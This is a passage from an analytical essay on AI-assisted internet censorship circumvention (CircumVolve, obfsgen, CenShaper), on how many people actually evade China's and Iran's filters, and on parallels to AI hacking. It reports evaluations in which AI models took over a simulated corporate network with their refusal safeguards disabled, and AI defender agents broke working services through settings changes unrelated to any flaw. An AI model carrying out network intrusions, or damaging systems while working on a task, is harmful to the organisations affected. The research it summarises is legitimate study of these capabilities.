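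They found 47 distinct strategies, 27 of them new to the research literature as far as they knew. In each country, they found at least one for every protocol they tested there. China Digital Times' *【CDT报告汇】GFW Report使用AI突破防火墙，反审查技术迎来新进展（外二篇）* (2026) lists 34 for China, 20 for Iran, 17 for Pakistan and 10 for Kazakhstan. These add up to 81, so the average strategy worked in about 1.7 countries. The totals don't rank the four censors by quality, because the researchers didn't test the same protocols in every country.

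A hundred rounds of the search cost about $10 in fees for the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Counting only the runs that found a way through, the median cost before the first success was under $1, or fewer than about ten rounds. Neither figure includes rented servers or the researchers' time, but almost any project could afford the model's fees.

The tests were also fairly inconspicuous. *$1 of GPT-5.1 Tokens Found New Ways Around China's Great Firewall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each test sent about 80 kilobytes and received about 150, with pauses of 25 to 45 seconds between tests. At that pace, a hundred tests include 40 to 75 minutes of waiting. A censor could still notice them because they send malformed packets that few ordinary users would produce.

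### How far CircumVolve reaches

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the language model. Four years earlier, *GET /out* found 86 strategies for only two protocols without using a language model. The two studies may count distinct strategies differently, so the totals aren't comparable. The model probably helped most by letting one system handle five protocols, including two that encrypt their contents. The researchers also suggest that some of the DNS strategies would be hard to find by random variation alone.

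CircumVolve used only GPT-5.1, which was about a year old when the paper appeared, so newer models may well find more. For TLS and QUIC, it rewrote only the first packet of a connection. It didn't cover proprietary protocols or fully encrypted ones such as Shadowsocks, where the whole connection looks random. It also relied on censorship experts to design the scoring test and the prompts.

These strategies also work only against filters that examine standard protocols and react to something forbidden in them. If a censor has blocked a server's IP address, disguising the site's name in the first packet makes no difference. During Iran's long shutdown, the state company's gateway discarded nearly everything, so there was no rule about site names to evade.

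Users benefit only after developers have built a strategy into a tool. The researchers released their code, prompts and successful strategies, and China Digital Times reports that they have begun working with VPN providers. As of November 22, however, most of the code had no licence, so other projects were unsure how they could reuse it. The researchers hope eventually to automate the whole process, from measuring a block to finding a way around it. Several of them have also worked on CensorAlert, which uses language-model agents to collect and analyse reports of censorship and could help people start looking for a fix sooner. PETS (2026), a privacy research symposium, lists CensorAlert among its papers.

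### Traffic on a schedule

Even after a strategy gets a connection started, a censor can still recognize a tunnel by the shape of its traffic, and adding padding and delays often doesn't prevent this. Two systems published in November 2026 use generative models to produce traffic patterns for tunnels to follow.

The first, obfsgen, sets its own schedule for when to send each encrypted record and how large to make it. Data from the browser waits in a buffer. When a record is due, obfsgen fills it from the buffer and pads any remaining space.

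The schedule has to resemble ordinary traffic, and Wu and colleagues rejected simpler ways of generating it. Replaying recorded connections would repeat the same rare patterns too often, and a censor who had the recordings could match the traffic to them. A table that predicts each record from the previous two, using 3,499 symbols for record sizes and times, would need 3,499³ entries, or about 43 billion. That is far too many to fill from the roughly 300 million records the researchers had.

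They instead trained a small neural network, with about 7 million parameters, on connections recorded at a university gateway over 33 days. It predicts each record from all the earlier ones in the connection, choosing first the size and then the time:

p(connection) = product over all records i of p(sizeᵢ | earlier records) × p(timeᵢ | sizeᵢ, earlier records)

Sampling from these probabilities produces a new schedule. The same formula gives unusual connections a low probability, so a censor could use a similar model to flag them.

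A censor that looked for known tunnels did little better than guessing at detecting obfsgen's traffic. The researchers call its protection against a censor that flags anything unusual reasonable. But a censor with a copy of the model's weights could still recognise the traffic moderately well, which is a practical problem for a public tool because a censor can usually download whatever users can. Wu and colleagues designed obfsgen so that each deployment can learn from different traffic, which should limit what a censor can learn about other models from one stolen copy. The developers have released the software but mark it as not yet ready for production use.

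### A different disguise for every proxy

CenShaper, the second system, gives each proxy a different real server to imitate. Hussain and colleagues call this server the proxy's persona. They studied about 12 million TLS connections at an American internet provider that serves a million people, and measured how far each server's traffic differed from TLS traffic in general:

H = [2 × D(server, others) − D(server, server) − D(others, others)] ÷ [2 × D(server, others)]

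D is the average difference between the packet patterns of two connections, one drawn at random from each named group. If the server's traffic is just like everyone else's, the three averages are equal and H is zero; the maximum is 100%. The median server scored 14% for TLS 1.3, the current version, and 19% for the older TLS 1.2. Only a tenth of servers scored below 7%. A proxy that imitated the average of all web traffic would therefore be unlike almost any real server.

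CenShaper learns general patterns from many servers and then adapts them to one persona. About 160 recorded connections are enough for most busy servers. It sets the direction, size and timing of the first 20 packets after the TLS handshake, and pads, splits or delays the proxy's data to fit. The user's software and the proxy calculate the same schedule from a secret they already share, so they don't need to exchange extra messages that a censor could spot.

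The researchers then trained classifiers to detect the result, first using the patterns that CenShaper generated and then using real proxy software in a testbed. They let each classifier wrongly flag 1% of ordinary connections.

| What the classifier had trained on | Generated patterns it detected | Proxy connections it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitations of other servers only | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| Imitations of other servers for the same site or service | 29% | not reported |
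| Imitations of the servers it was tested on | 56% | 77% |

CenShaper also reduced the detection rate of the nested-handshake method from over 85% to about 3%, but a censor can choose another method. The jump from 8.2% to 77% is more serious because it shows how much of the protection depends on the censor not having seen the disguise.

The difference grows when a censor combines evidence from many connections to a busy server. By the formula that Wails and colleagues used, a detector that catches 8.2% of proxy connections and wrongly flags 1% of others needs about 5,600 connections to identify a server with a one-in-a-million chance of error. If it catches 77%, it needs only 51. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, but an unfamiliar persona clearly lets a proxy run much longer before the censor identifies it.

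A censor can learn a persona by using the proxy as an ordinary customer. If every proxy has its own persona, this reveals little about the others, and the censor already has that proxy's address. But a provider that reuses personas risks losing several proxies at once. A censor might also run CenShaper itself and generate imitations of many popular servers, so that few personas would be new to its classifier. The tests didn't cover active probing or anything after the first 20 packets.

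*One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (Ling, Gan and Qian, 2026) describes FlowPaint, a system that turns packet headers into a coloured picture with one row per packet. An image-editing model follows a typed instruction that names the censor and repaints the picture to resemble harmless traffic. FlowPaint then converts the picture back into packets. The model's training examples came from Geneva and another automated tool, UPGen. FlowPaint did better than earlier tools against learned classifiers and filters modelled on the Great Firewall. However, it leaves the encrypted contents unchanged, so it doesn't address filters that examine how random the contents look, like the one China used against Shadowsocks.

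Training a model to fool a particular classifier may work only until the censor retrains that classifier. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to packet sizes and timing misled a detector, but a censor could make those changes ineffective by retraining the detector on the altered traffic. It can collect that traffic as soon as people start using the tool. This is one reason both new systems aim to resemble real traffic, whatever detector the censor has.

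### What censors have built and what they have planned

In published research, machine learning has helped the censor's side a great deal. One example is the neural network that Wails and colleagues tested against obfs4. But researchers who want to improve circumvention tools did most of this work, and there is much less evidence about what censors themselves use.

The leaked Geedge code recognises circumvention tools by the sizes and directions of their packets, but it might do so with either a trained classifier or hand-written rules. The code is therefore firm evidence of traffic analysis but weaker evidence of machine learning. It also doesn't show which customers have turned the feature on.

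A leaked configuration file shows how a filter at Kazakhtelecom, Kazakhstan's main telecom company, is set up. According to Lantern, the file contains blocklists of addresses and whole networks, switches for blocking file-sharing protocols such as BitTorrent, and a temporary blacklist that expires after 180 seconds. Changes to the lists take effect within about a second. These are all conventional rules, but the filter can also collect details of websites' TLS certificates and send them to a central system. Engineers could train a classifier on such data, though the file doesn't show that anyone has.

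Russia has announced more machine-learning censorship than anyone has observed it using. A government draft set a goal of blocking 95% of VPNs with the help of AI, but a later draft reportedly dropped it. Roskomnadzor's machine-learning filter has separate funding, so dropping the goal doesn't mean the project has ended. The spending on the filter that The Moscow Times reported equals about 4% of Russia's three-year budget for traffic filtering, but it doesn't show how well the filter works.

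Even the 95% would be hard to interpret. If it referred to VPN services, Russia could reach it and still miss a few very popular ones. If it referred to connections, the result would depend on whether users kept trying after a failure. A detection target also means little without a limit on wrongful blocks, since a filter that stops all encrypted traffic stops every VPN.

In 2025 Xue and colleagues knew of no censor that used deep learning on live traffic. Censors have often had easier options, such as China's simple test for random-looking traffic and Russia's use of phone apps to check for VPNs.

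### Could a censor search its own filter?

A censor could run a search like CircumVolve's against its own equipment and fix the weaknesses it finds. Unlike the researchers, its engineers could test a private copy of the filter without pauses or fear of discovery, and they could see exactly which rule a strategy had evaded. The code and prompts are public, and the anoni.net community also thinks a censor could run such a search without much difficulty.

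CircumVolve's developers acknowledge that publication may help censors close gaps before any tool has used them. They published anyway because they think a well-funded censor could find the same techniques on its own and would still need time, perhaps months, to change its working systems. This argument is reasonable for the strategies they found, but less reassuring about the method, which a censor can use again each time it updates its filter.

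Censors already do some of this by hand. An internal report in the Geedge leak describes researchers testing DPYProxy, a public tool that splits up the message containing a site's name, against the Great Firewall from inside China. They ran the same tests from a server in Germany for comparison. Automation would speed up this testing. Lantern reports that a 2024 study found the Great Firewall had blocked evasion techniques that researchers had reported earlier and had become better at reassembling fragmented packets.

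In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders gain when both sides find the same flaws. If censors and circumventors test the same filter with the same program and language model, they should find many of the same gaps. A censor, as the filter's defender, could then search first and close many of those gaps before anyone outside found them. Circumventors tend to publish all their work, so the censor would have access to their search method.

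But in that model, a flaw stops mattering once the defender finds it, whereas a filter is harder to fix. Many gaps exist because the designers chose not to examine everything. Closing them requires storing and processing more of everyone's packets, and China's QUIC filter was already short of computing power. A search program can find a gap within hours, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the extra equipment needed to close it.

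Differences between destination servers also make filtering harder. *GET /out* found that one server may accept an odd message that another rejects. A filter would have to anticipate how every type and version of server interprets such a message, including foreign servers the censor has never tested. CircumVolve's developers similarly argue that evaders "need only one overlooked edge case". The censor can avoid this problem by blocking all irregular messages, but some ordinary software sends them too, so innocent traffic would also be blocked.

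A filter's position in the network also affects how easily it can be repaired. In Kazakhstan and Pakistan, which both buy Chinese censorship equipment, the QUIC filter is directly in the path of the traffic and discards the offending packet. China's firewall lets that packet through and drops the ones that follow. A filter in the path can hold back an ambiguous message before the server receives it, but one that reacts afterwards may be too late, and moving it is a much larger project than correcting its code.

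Language models could help write repairs as well as find gaps. A model that can produce working code for five protocols should also help an engineer make a filter interpret them correctly. An altered query got past China's first repair of Wallbleed, and an automated search might have found that query on the first day.

CircumVolve's 47 strategies and the programs that carry them out are public, so researchers can use them to test how quickly censors close known gaps. If most strategies still work a year after publication, even though popular tools have adopted them, something other than finding the gaps was holding the censors back. If China closes them within weeks but Kazakhstan and Pakistan don't, the speed of a repair probably depends on who maintains the equipment. A strategy that no tool adopts would be much less informative, since the censor would have little reason to block it.

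### Has automation helped the side that lacked experts?

Claim 4 is that automation most helps the side that was short of skilled labour. Circumventors were short of it before these tools appeared. Levin described a slow, laborious process, and CircumVolve's developers call their own community "comparatively under-resourced". Censors may lack experts too, especially in smaller countries, but they can pay a contractor such as Geedge.

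There is fairly good evidence that automation helps researchers find new methods of evasion. Geneva cut the work from months to hours, and CircumVolve extended automated search to encrypted protocols for about the price of a meal. Both let a small group of researchers do nearly as much as a larger one. Someone with expertise still has to recognise a new kind of block and design a test for it, so a project with one good censorship researcher gains more from these tools than a project with none.

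Whether circumventors now respond faster overall is a different question, because finding a method is only one part of the delay:

response time = time to notice + time to find a method + time to build it in + time to reach users

In the Shadowsocks case, nearly all the delay came before developers learned of a countermeasure, so a quick automated search could have removed most of it. CircumVolve hasn't been tried on that type of traffic, but the firewall's rules applied only to the first packet, which is the kind of thing such a search can vary. In the QUIC case, a countermeasure was public before the filter existed, so a faster search would have saved very little time.

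Nobody has measured how much automation has shortened censors' response times, so the two sides can't yet be compared. Circumventors' gains are easier to observe because researchers publish them. A censor that used a language model to repair its filter would have no reason to announce it, and outsiders would notice only that old tricks had started to fail sooner.

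## Counted in people who get through, who has been winning?

Researchers usually call an evasion technique successful if a test connection reaches a blocked site. A government has more reason to care how many of its citizens use such techniques and what they read when they do. By that standard, circumvention has been much less successful, at least in China.

### Estimates for China

China publishes no figures on how many people get past its internet censorship. Batke and Edelson, in *IV. Evading the Locknet*, report outside estimates of about 30% of internet users for 2015 and 2018 and about 3% for 2022. They warn that such estimates often rely on small samples or online surveys, or come with no explanation of the method. If the number of people getting through doubled in 2023, as one news report said, the 2022 estimate would still imply a share well below 10%.

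A tenfold fall is hard to believe when the methods differ so much, though China's crackdown on VPNs, which began in 2017, could explain some decline. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) cites estimates of 3% to 15% from before the crackdown, so low figures aren't new. The circumvention tool Lantern gives firmer evidence of a decline. It had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later, though some of the users it lost may have moved to other tools.

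Surveys can easily produce figures that are too high. GWI, a market research company, estimated that 25% of Chinese internet users, and 51% of those who used VPNs, had visited Facebook. If a VPN had been the only way to reach Facebook, about half of Chinese internet users (25 ÷ 51) would have to be VPN users, which is higher than even the highest estimates. Some respondents may have used another kind of proxy or visited Facebook while abroad. People who answer online surveys may also differ from the rest of the population.

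Counts of app downloads have the opposite problem. TechRadar's *China ranks last in VPN adoption globally* explains why one such ranking probably misses many people. Google's app store isn't available in mainland China, Apple's Chinese store is severely restricted, and the ranking left out Chinese users with foreign store accounts.

Both methods may also miss customers of China's black-market "airports". Local governments that prosecuted sellers have reported thousands or tens of thousands of customers for a single service. These services charge roughly $2 to $26 a month, and the media researcher Patrick Boehler, whom Batke and Edelson interviewed, takes the low prices as a sign that use is widespread. Some customers buy a box that brings foreign television to their home Wi-Fi, and may not realise they are getting around censorship.

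### What leaked traffic data adds

The Geedge leak contains a better source, weekly reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang, the heavily policed region in northwest China where most Uyghurs live. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) analysed the reports for January to July 2023, which cover two of the region's three big carriers.

They estimated a minimum from the foreign service with the most users. On an average day about 48,000 IP addresses in Xinjiang contacted Google. Batke and Edelson roughly doubled this to allow for the missing carrier and divided by the population:

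100,000 ÷ 25,000,000 = 0.4%

To get an upper bound, they assumed that all traffic to and from foreign countries went through VPNs. That traffic averaged just over 4% of the total. They concluded that the percentage of people using VPNs was probably in the low single digits, and that it would still be in single digits elsewhere in China even if use there were two or three times as high.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two limits are looser than they look. Each visitor to Google transferred only about 1.7 megabytes per day, less than a search normally takes, so many of the 48,000 probably never got a working connection. On the other hand, Geedge's equipment couldn't read the destination of traffic inside a black-market VPN, so the count leaves out the people who tried hardest to hide.

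The maximum is a share of traffic, which isn't the same as a share of people. If VPN users and everyone else transfer similar amounts of data,

share of people using VPNs = share of traffic in VPNs ÷ share of each user's traffic sent through a VPN

Someone who turns on a VPN for an hour and spends the rest of the day on Chinese apps might send a quarter of their traffic through it. If that were typical, 4% of traffic could come from 16% of people. The true figure should be lower, because much foreign traffic doesn't use a VPN, but the leaked reports don't show how much lower.

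Xinjiang is also an unusual place to measure demand. Officials there have punished people severely just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson argue that the filters worked in much the same way as in the rest of China, so any difference in VPN use probably comes from fear. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the difference.

Even in Xinjiang, the number of WhatsApp users on one carrier rose by several orders of magnitude within a few weeks in late May and early June 2023. A new tool or a change in the filters may have let them through. At its peak, WhatsApp made up only about 0.1% of all traffic.

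### The crackdown of 2026

In early April 2026 China began a more coordinated campaign against unauthorised foreign connections. According to leaked or reported notices in Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* (2026), the industry ministry met the three main telecom companies on April 7 to tighten control of cross-border lines. A notice in Shaanxi province required companies to block all traffic to places outside the mainland, including Hong Kong and Taiwan, or lose their service immediately without a refund. An engineer in Suzhou told Chinascope that the authorities used to give companies a warning or time to comply.

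On April 28 LetsVPN, a popular service known for always working, announced that it was leaving mainland China (Lü 2026, *LetsVPN, touted as 'always on,' ceases operations in mainland China*). In a statement quoted in HRIC's *Digital Rights Report*, the company said its staff had spent 20 days adjusting the system "almost hourly" without restoring reliable connections. Other routes may have stayed open, but LetsVPN wanted to keep its customers and could not find a route that worked for them.

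Since September, universities and hospitals have also begun to look for individual users. China Digital Times compiled examples from posts by a well-known account on X. One university in Gansu reportedly listed the students who had used circumvention tools on the campus network and timed their visits to foreign social media to the second. A college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan contract for a system to profile each user and recognise at least 200 "airports" (commercial proxy services). University websites carried warnings that a record of circumvention could cost students scholarships, graduate places or government jobs. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) infers from the tender documents that the emphasis is shifting from blocking circumvention to identifying and catching the people who do it.

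This makes detection errors matter less to the censor. At the border, a false alarm can break a business connection, but on a campus it leads to an awkward conversation. In an anonymous and unconfirmed account, a student in Zhejiang complained of being called in after visiting the websites of an English exam and two foreign immigration departments, without using any circumvention tool. If the account is true, the mistake did the university almost no harm and probably made other students more cautious.

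### A free way out for students in Beijing

In an experiment begun before the crackdowns, Chen and Yang (2019, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) tested how many people would use a good circumvention tool if it were free and easy to get. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities without mentioning circumvention. At the more prestigious university, 22% of participants already used a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at the other. Usage at the first university is therefore a poor guide to usage at the second, let alone in the country as a whole.

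Chen and Yang left out existing users and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast commercial tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. They also gave randomly chosen students encouragement, in the form of newsletters about blocked foreign news sites for two months and quizzes for another two months. The quizzes paid $2.50 for correct answers, which students could find through the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. The subscription let the researchers see which foreign sites each student visited, according to an earlier draft by Chen and Yang.

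Without encouragement, only 55% of the students activated the circumvention tool, according to Chen and Yang's September 2018 draft. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week, so a general lack of interest in free gifts doesn't explain the lower figure. About 73% of those who activated the circumvention tool went on to use it actively, or 40% of everyone who received it.

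The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of that time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites. So the free tool was fairly successful at getting students past the firewall but led very few of them to read banned news, although Chen and Yang couldn't see what they read on encrypted social media.

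Encouragement raised the share of students who activated the tool by 14 percentage points, to about 69%. The newsletters alone had little effect on how much news students read. Once the paid quizzes began, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to continue. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the experiment, reports that exposed students knew more about censored protests and trusted the government less.

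Chen and Yang concluded that students had underestimated the value of foreign news. Yang explained in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that these students had grown up with a blocked internet, and many found that it suited them. It is also hard to look for a story you don't know exists. News spread slowly between students, too. If one student read about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

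The two economists calculated from these results that the firewall could survive if many more students got free access, but might not if all of them also got the encouragement. In the model, that is because enough students would then read foreign news to inform the rest. The calculation extrapolates a long way from an experiment on about 1,500 students, and it assumes the government's response wouldn't change. Fear also seemed to matter little to these students in 2015, but it may matter more now that universities keep lists.

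### The day China blocked Instagram

A sudden block can create the demand for circumvention that free access didn't. On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. An average of 6,368 people in the sample posted each day before the block and 3,376 did afterwards, so about 53% had found a way around it or already had one.

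Many people had to find a VPN in a hurry. An app called VPN Express went from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in one day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 million and 16 million people got around the firewall to keep using Instagram. The range is wide because they had to guess how many users tag their location and how many post on a given day.

People who had installed a VPN to get to their photos could then reach everything else. More users in China joined Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years, and the new users began to follow activists and read blocked political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It depends only on a habit that people want to keep, so it can happen even if they aren't angry about censorship and had no earlier interest in politics.

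The censor still got much of what it presumably wanted, since nearly half the posters disappeared. VPNs were also unusually easy to get in 2014, when people could quickly download one from Apple's Chinese store. The store no longer offers them to ordinary users. In 2022 the Olympic skier Eileen Gu told a critic on Instagram that anyone in China could get a VPN free from the App Store, and a user of the Chinese platform Weibo replied that this was "technically and practically forbidden". If China blocked a popular foreign app today, a smaller share of its users than in 2014 could probably keep using it.

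### Why small obstacles are enough

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist and co-author of the Instagram study, argues that a censor doesn't have to make information impossible to reach. People are impatient, so making information slightly slower or more expensive to get can greatly reduce how many bother, especially if they don't notice the censorship. When a censor slows down a page, it looks much like an ordinary bad connection. An article from the Open Technology Fund, which finances circumvention tools, makes the same point about the Great Firewall, with Instagram as the exception.

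A simple inequality shows how the pieces fit together. Someone will use a circumvention tool if

V > M + T + (p × L)

where V is the value of what lies beyond the firewall, M is the price of the tool, T is the time and trouble it takes, p is the chance of punishment, and L is the harm the punishment would do. Chen and Yang reduced M and T almost to nothing, but for foreign news V was often lower still. The Instagram block suddenly gave millions of people a high V and left the obstacles where they were.

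China has worked on every term. Removing VPNs from app stores and deleting online advice about where to find them both raise T. A filter that misses most connections also raises T, because a tool that keeps failing is a nuisance to use. Domestic services reduce V. One person who wanted to move a family chat to Signal gave up because everyone else the family knew was on WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of respondents didn't know that sites such as Google were inaccessible.

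Punishment works partly because users can't tell who will be punished, so they may behave as if the probability, p, were higher than it is. Batke and Edelson say that the vast majority of people who circumvent censorship never suffer serious harm, and that prison or very large fines are extremely rare. The new campus systems could raise p itself while keeping the loss, L, fairly small, with a warning or a note in a student's file.

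### Iran and Russia

Circumvention is much more common in Iran. Psiphon's numbers from the June 2025 shutdown imply that about 4.5 million people there, or 5% of the population, normally use that one tool at the same time. The minimum for Xinjiang is 0.4% over a whole day, across all tools. The two figures measure different things, but that doesn't easily explain so large a gap.

The main difference between Iran and China is probably what people would lose without a circumvention tool. Many Iranians relied on Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram before Iran had domestic alternatives, often to make a living. For a shopkeeper with customers on Instagram, V is a month's income. Iran's domestic apps only partly replace these services. China blocked Twitter in 2009, and many younger Chinese users have never depended on it.

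Russia also blocked services that people were already using. Statista's *Iran Protests* (2022) reports that Russian demand for VPNs rose by more than 2,600% after the invasion of Ukraine, to more than 27 times the earlier level, but it doesn't give the share of Russians who use one. Russia has strong domestic social networks and shops, which should keep that share lower than in a country without them. Russia also plans to have popular apps turn away people with an active VPN, which would make little sense if hardly anyone had one. The plan raises T every time a user has to switch the VPN off to visit a shop.

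Russia's ban on Telegram from 2018 to 2020 was a clearer failure for the censor. By the founder's count, about a fifth of the population was using the app when the ban ended. The company changed its own server addresses, so most users didn't have to find, install or pay for anything, which would have discouraged people. This is much harder for a website, whose readers must first get a separate tool.

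### Three answers to one question

Circumventors have usually been ahead if success means that a skilled person can get around the blocks, except during the most complete shutdowns in Iran. If it means that most of the population uses blocked services, China's government has been ahead for years, while Iran's has had to cut the country off from the internet to get a similar result. The Beijing experiment suggests that China's government is even further ahead if success means that people read banned political news.

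Claim 1, that the side needing only one success has the advantage, therefore fails for China's population as a whole, because most people stayed behind the firewall even though experts kept finding ways around it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the same investments A and D can favour either side, depending on what S measures.

China's lead also depends on demand, which can change faster than any filter. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the pandemic also had a gateway effect. A researcher at Freedom House told VOA that many people in China used VPNs to post on foreign platforms during the protests of late 2022. A tool with few users in an ordinary month may matter a great deal during a crisis, if people can still get it.

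## How far does the comparison carry over to AI-driven hacking and defense?

China's censors can tolerate a gap in the firewall as long as few people use it, but a company can lose its customer records through a single gap. This is probably the most important difference between censorship and cyber defense. Some of the other differences help the company.

### Seven features compared

In this table the censor and the company are both defenders. A feature is "shared" if it helps the same side in both contests, "reversed" if it helps opposite sides, and "absent" if hacking has no equivalent.

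| Feature | Internet censorship | Hacking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the terrain | The censor controls the cables, but not foreign servers or most protocols | The company controls its own machines, accounts and network | Shared: helps the defender |
| What one success is worth | One person reads a blocked page | One intruder may copy or lock a whole company's data | Reversed: now helps the attacker |
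| What a false alarm costs | Innocent traffic stops | A working service stops, or staff waste time | Shared: helps the attacker |
| How fast fixes spread | The censor can update many filters at once | Each organisation installs its own updates | Reversed: now helps the attacker |
| Whether gaps are finite | Circumventors keep making new ones | A given version of a program has a fixed number, mostly accidental | Absent: attackers seldom create the gaps |
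| Who sees whose methods | Circumventors publish their tools, while censors hide their filters | Attackers hide their tools, while many defenders use public software and announce their fixes | Reversed: now helps the attacker |
| Whether third parties can end a technique | Cloud companies ended most domain fronting | Software makers can fix a flaw, and AI companies can close accounts | Shared: helps the defender |

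All three reversed features leave a hacker better off than an equally skilled circumventor, so attack is probably easier in hacking than the censorship record suggests.

However, the gaps that hackers can exploit are finite. Circumventors can open new routes whenever they are losing, but hackers mostly have to wait for programmers to make mistakes. This makes OD-scaling, in which growth on both sides helps the attacker first and the defender later, more plausible for hacking than for censorship, though still not assured. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that new features, suppliers' changes and new employees all create openings, and that even a security fix can introduce a flaw.

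A company also has more control over its network than a censor has over a country's. It can require a second login step from every employee, remove a risky program, or limit a server to the three outside addresses it needs. A national allowlist that strict would block an enormous amount of legitimate traffic.

Third parties have less power over AI hacking than cloud companies had over domain fronting. Only a few large companies could offer a useful front, so when they withdrew, developers had few alternatives. An AI company can likewise refuse dangerous requests, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks. AISI found smaller gaps in a later evaluation, but warned that open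 models might not match the most recent jumps in capability. If open models do match them, an AI company's refusal delays access to a capability by months rather than preventing it.

### AI agents on both sides of a match

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, also tested AI attackers and defenders directly, in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team ran two AI agents at once, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One agent knew only the IP address of the opponent's machine and tried to break in. The other had full administrator access to its own team's machine and tried to find and fix the flaws. The site kept checking whether each machine's services worked, and teams lost points when a service failed.

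| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defending agent fixed a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| All of the above, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders did significantly better than the attackers if fixing one flaw counts as success (p = 0.019). If defenders also had to keep services running, neither side had a significant lead, but 46 teams are too few to show that the two sides were equal. The 95% confidence interval for break-ins versus fixes that kept services running extends from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Under the strictest definition of defense, attackers could be as much as 30 points ahead.

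A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two rates don't measure opposite outcomes. A defender could fix one flaw and still lose the machine through another, and a defender that did nothing counted as a failure even if nobody broke in. A machine's owner would care more that intruders stayed out in 33 of 46 cases, or 72%.

Teams often lost points because their services stopped working, and this is the result that best matches the censorship record. Eleven matches had a winner, but in only three did the winner capture a flag, the hidden file that proves a successful break-in. Outages decided the other eight. The defending agents frequently changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something. Censors have the same trouble when they block random-looking traffic, some of which is legitimate.

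One weakness of the study is that fifteen minutes was often too short for an attack with several stages. People also sometimes had to redirect agents that were stuck, and the researchers had built the software that ran the agents. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, which is from May 2025, so its result is a poor guide to how current models would perform in attack or defense.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

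AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AI attacks on a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's earlier simulations had weak points for a model to find, but nobody deliberately put one in this network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

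*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for the company's offices, system management and research. Its protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. Each model began on a computer that could reach the network but had no password for it. AISI's only instruction was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research section, which would give the model control of the Windows machines there. The models formed hypotheses about how the services worked, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools.

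| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

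Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the runs provide little evidence about how results would vary between networks.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Windows features that protect stored passwords were off because they didn't run well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. The results are therefore better evidence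 about how well the models can take over a network once inside it than about how well they can break in from the internet.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The network was small and lacked the old, neglected systems that often give intruders an easy way into a real company. It also had no cloud services, which most companies use, and it isn't obvious whether adding them would help the attacker or the defender.

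The most important missing element was an active defender. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to them. Suppose each step of an attack has a 5% chance of alerting someone who can stop it. If the chances are independent, an attack with 32 steps goes unnoticed with probability

0.95³² ≈ 19%

At 1% per step, the figure is about 72%. The effect a competent security team would have on AISI's result therefore depends heavily on how often the team notices something, which the test didn't measure.

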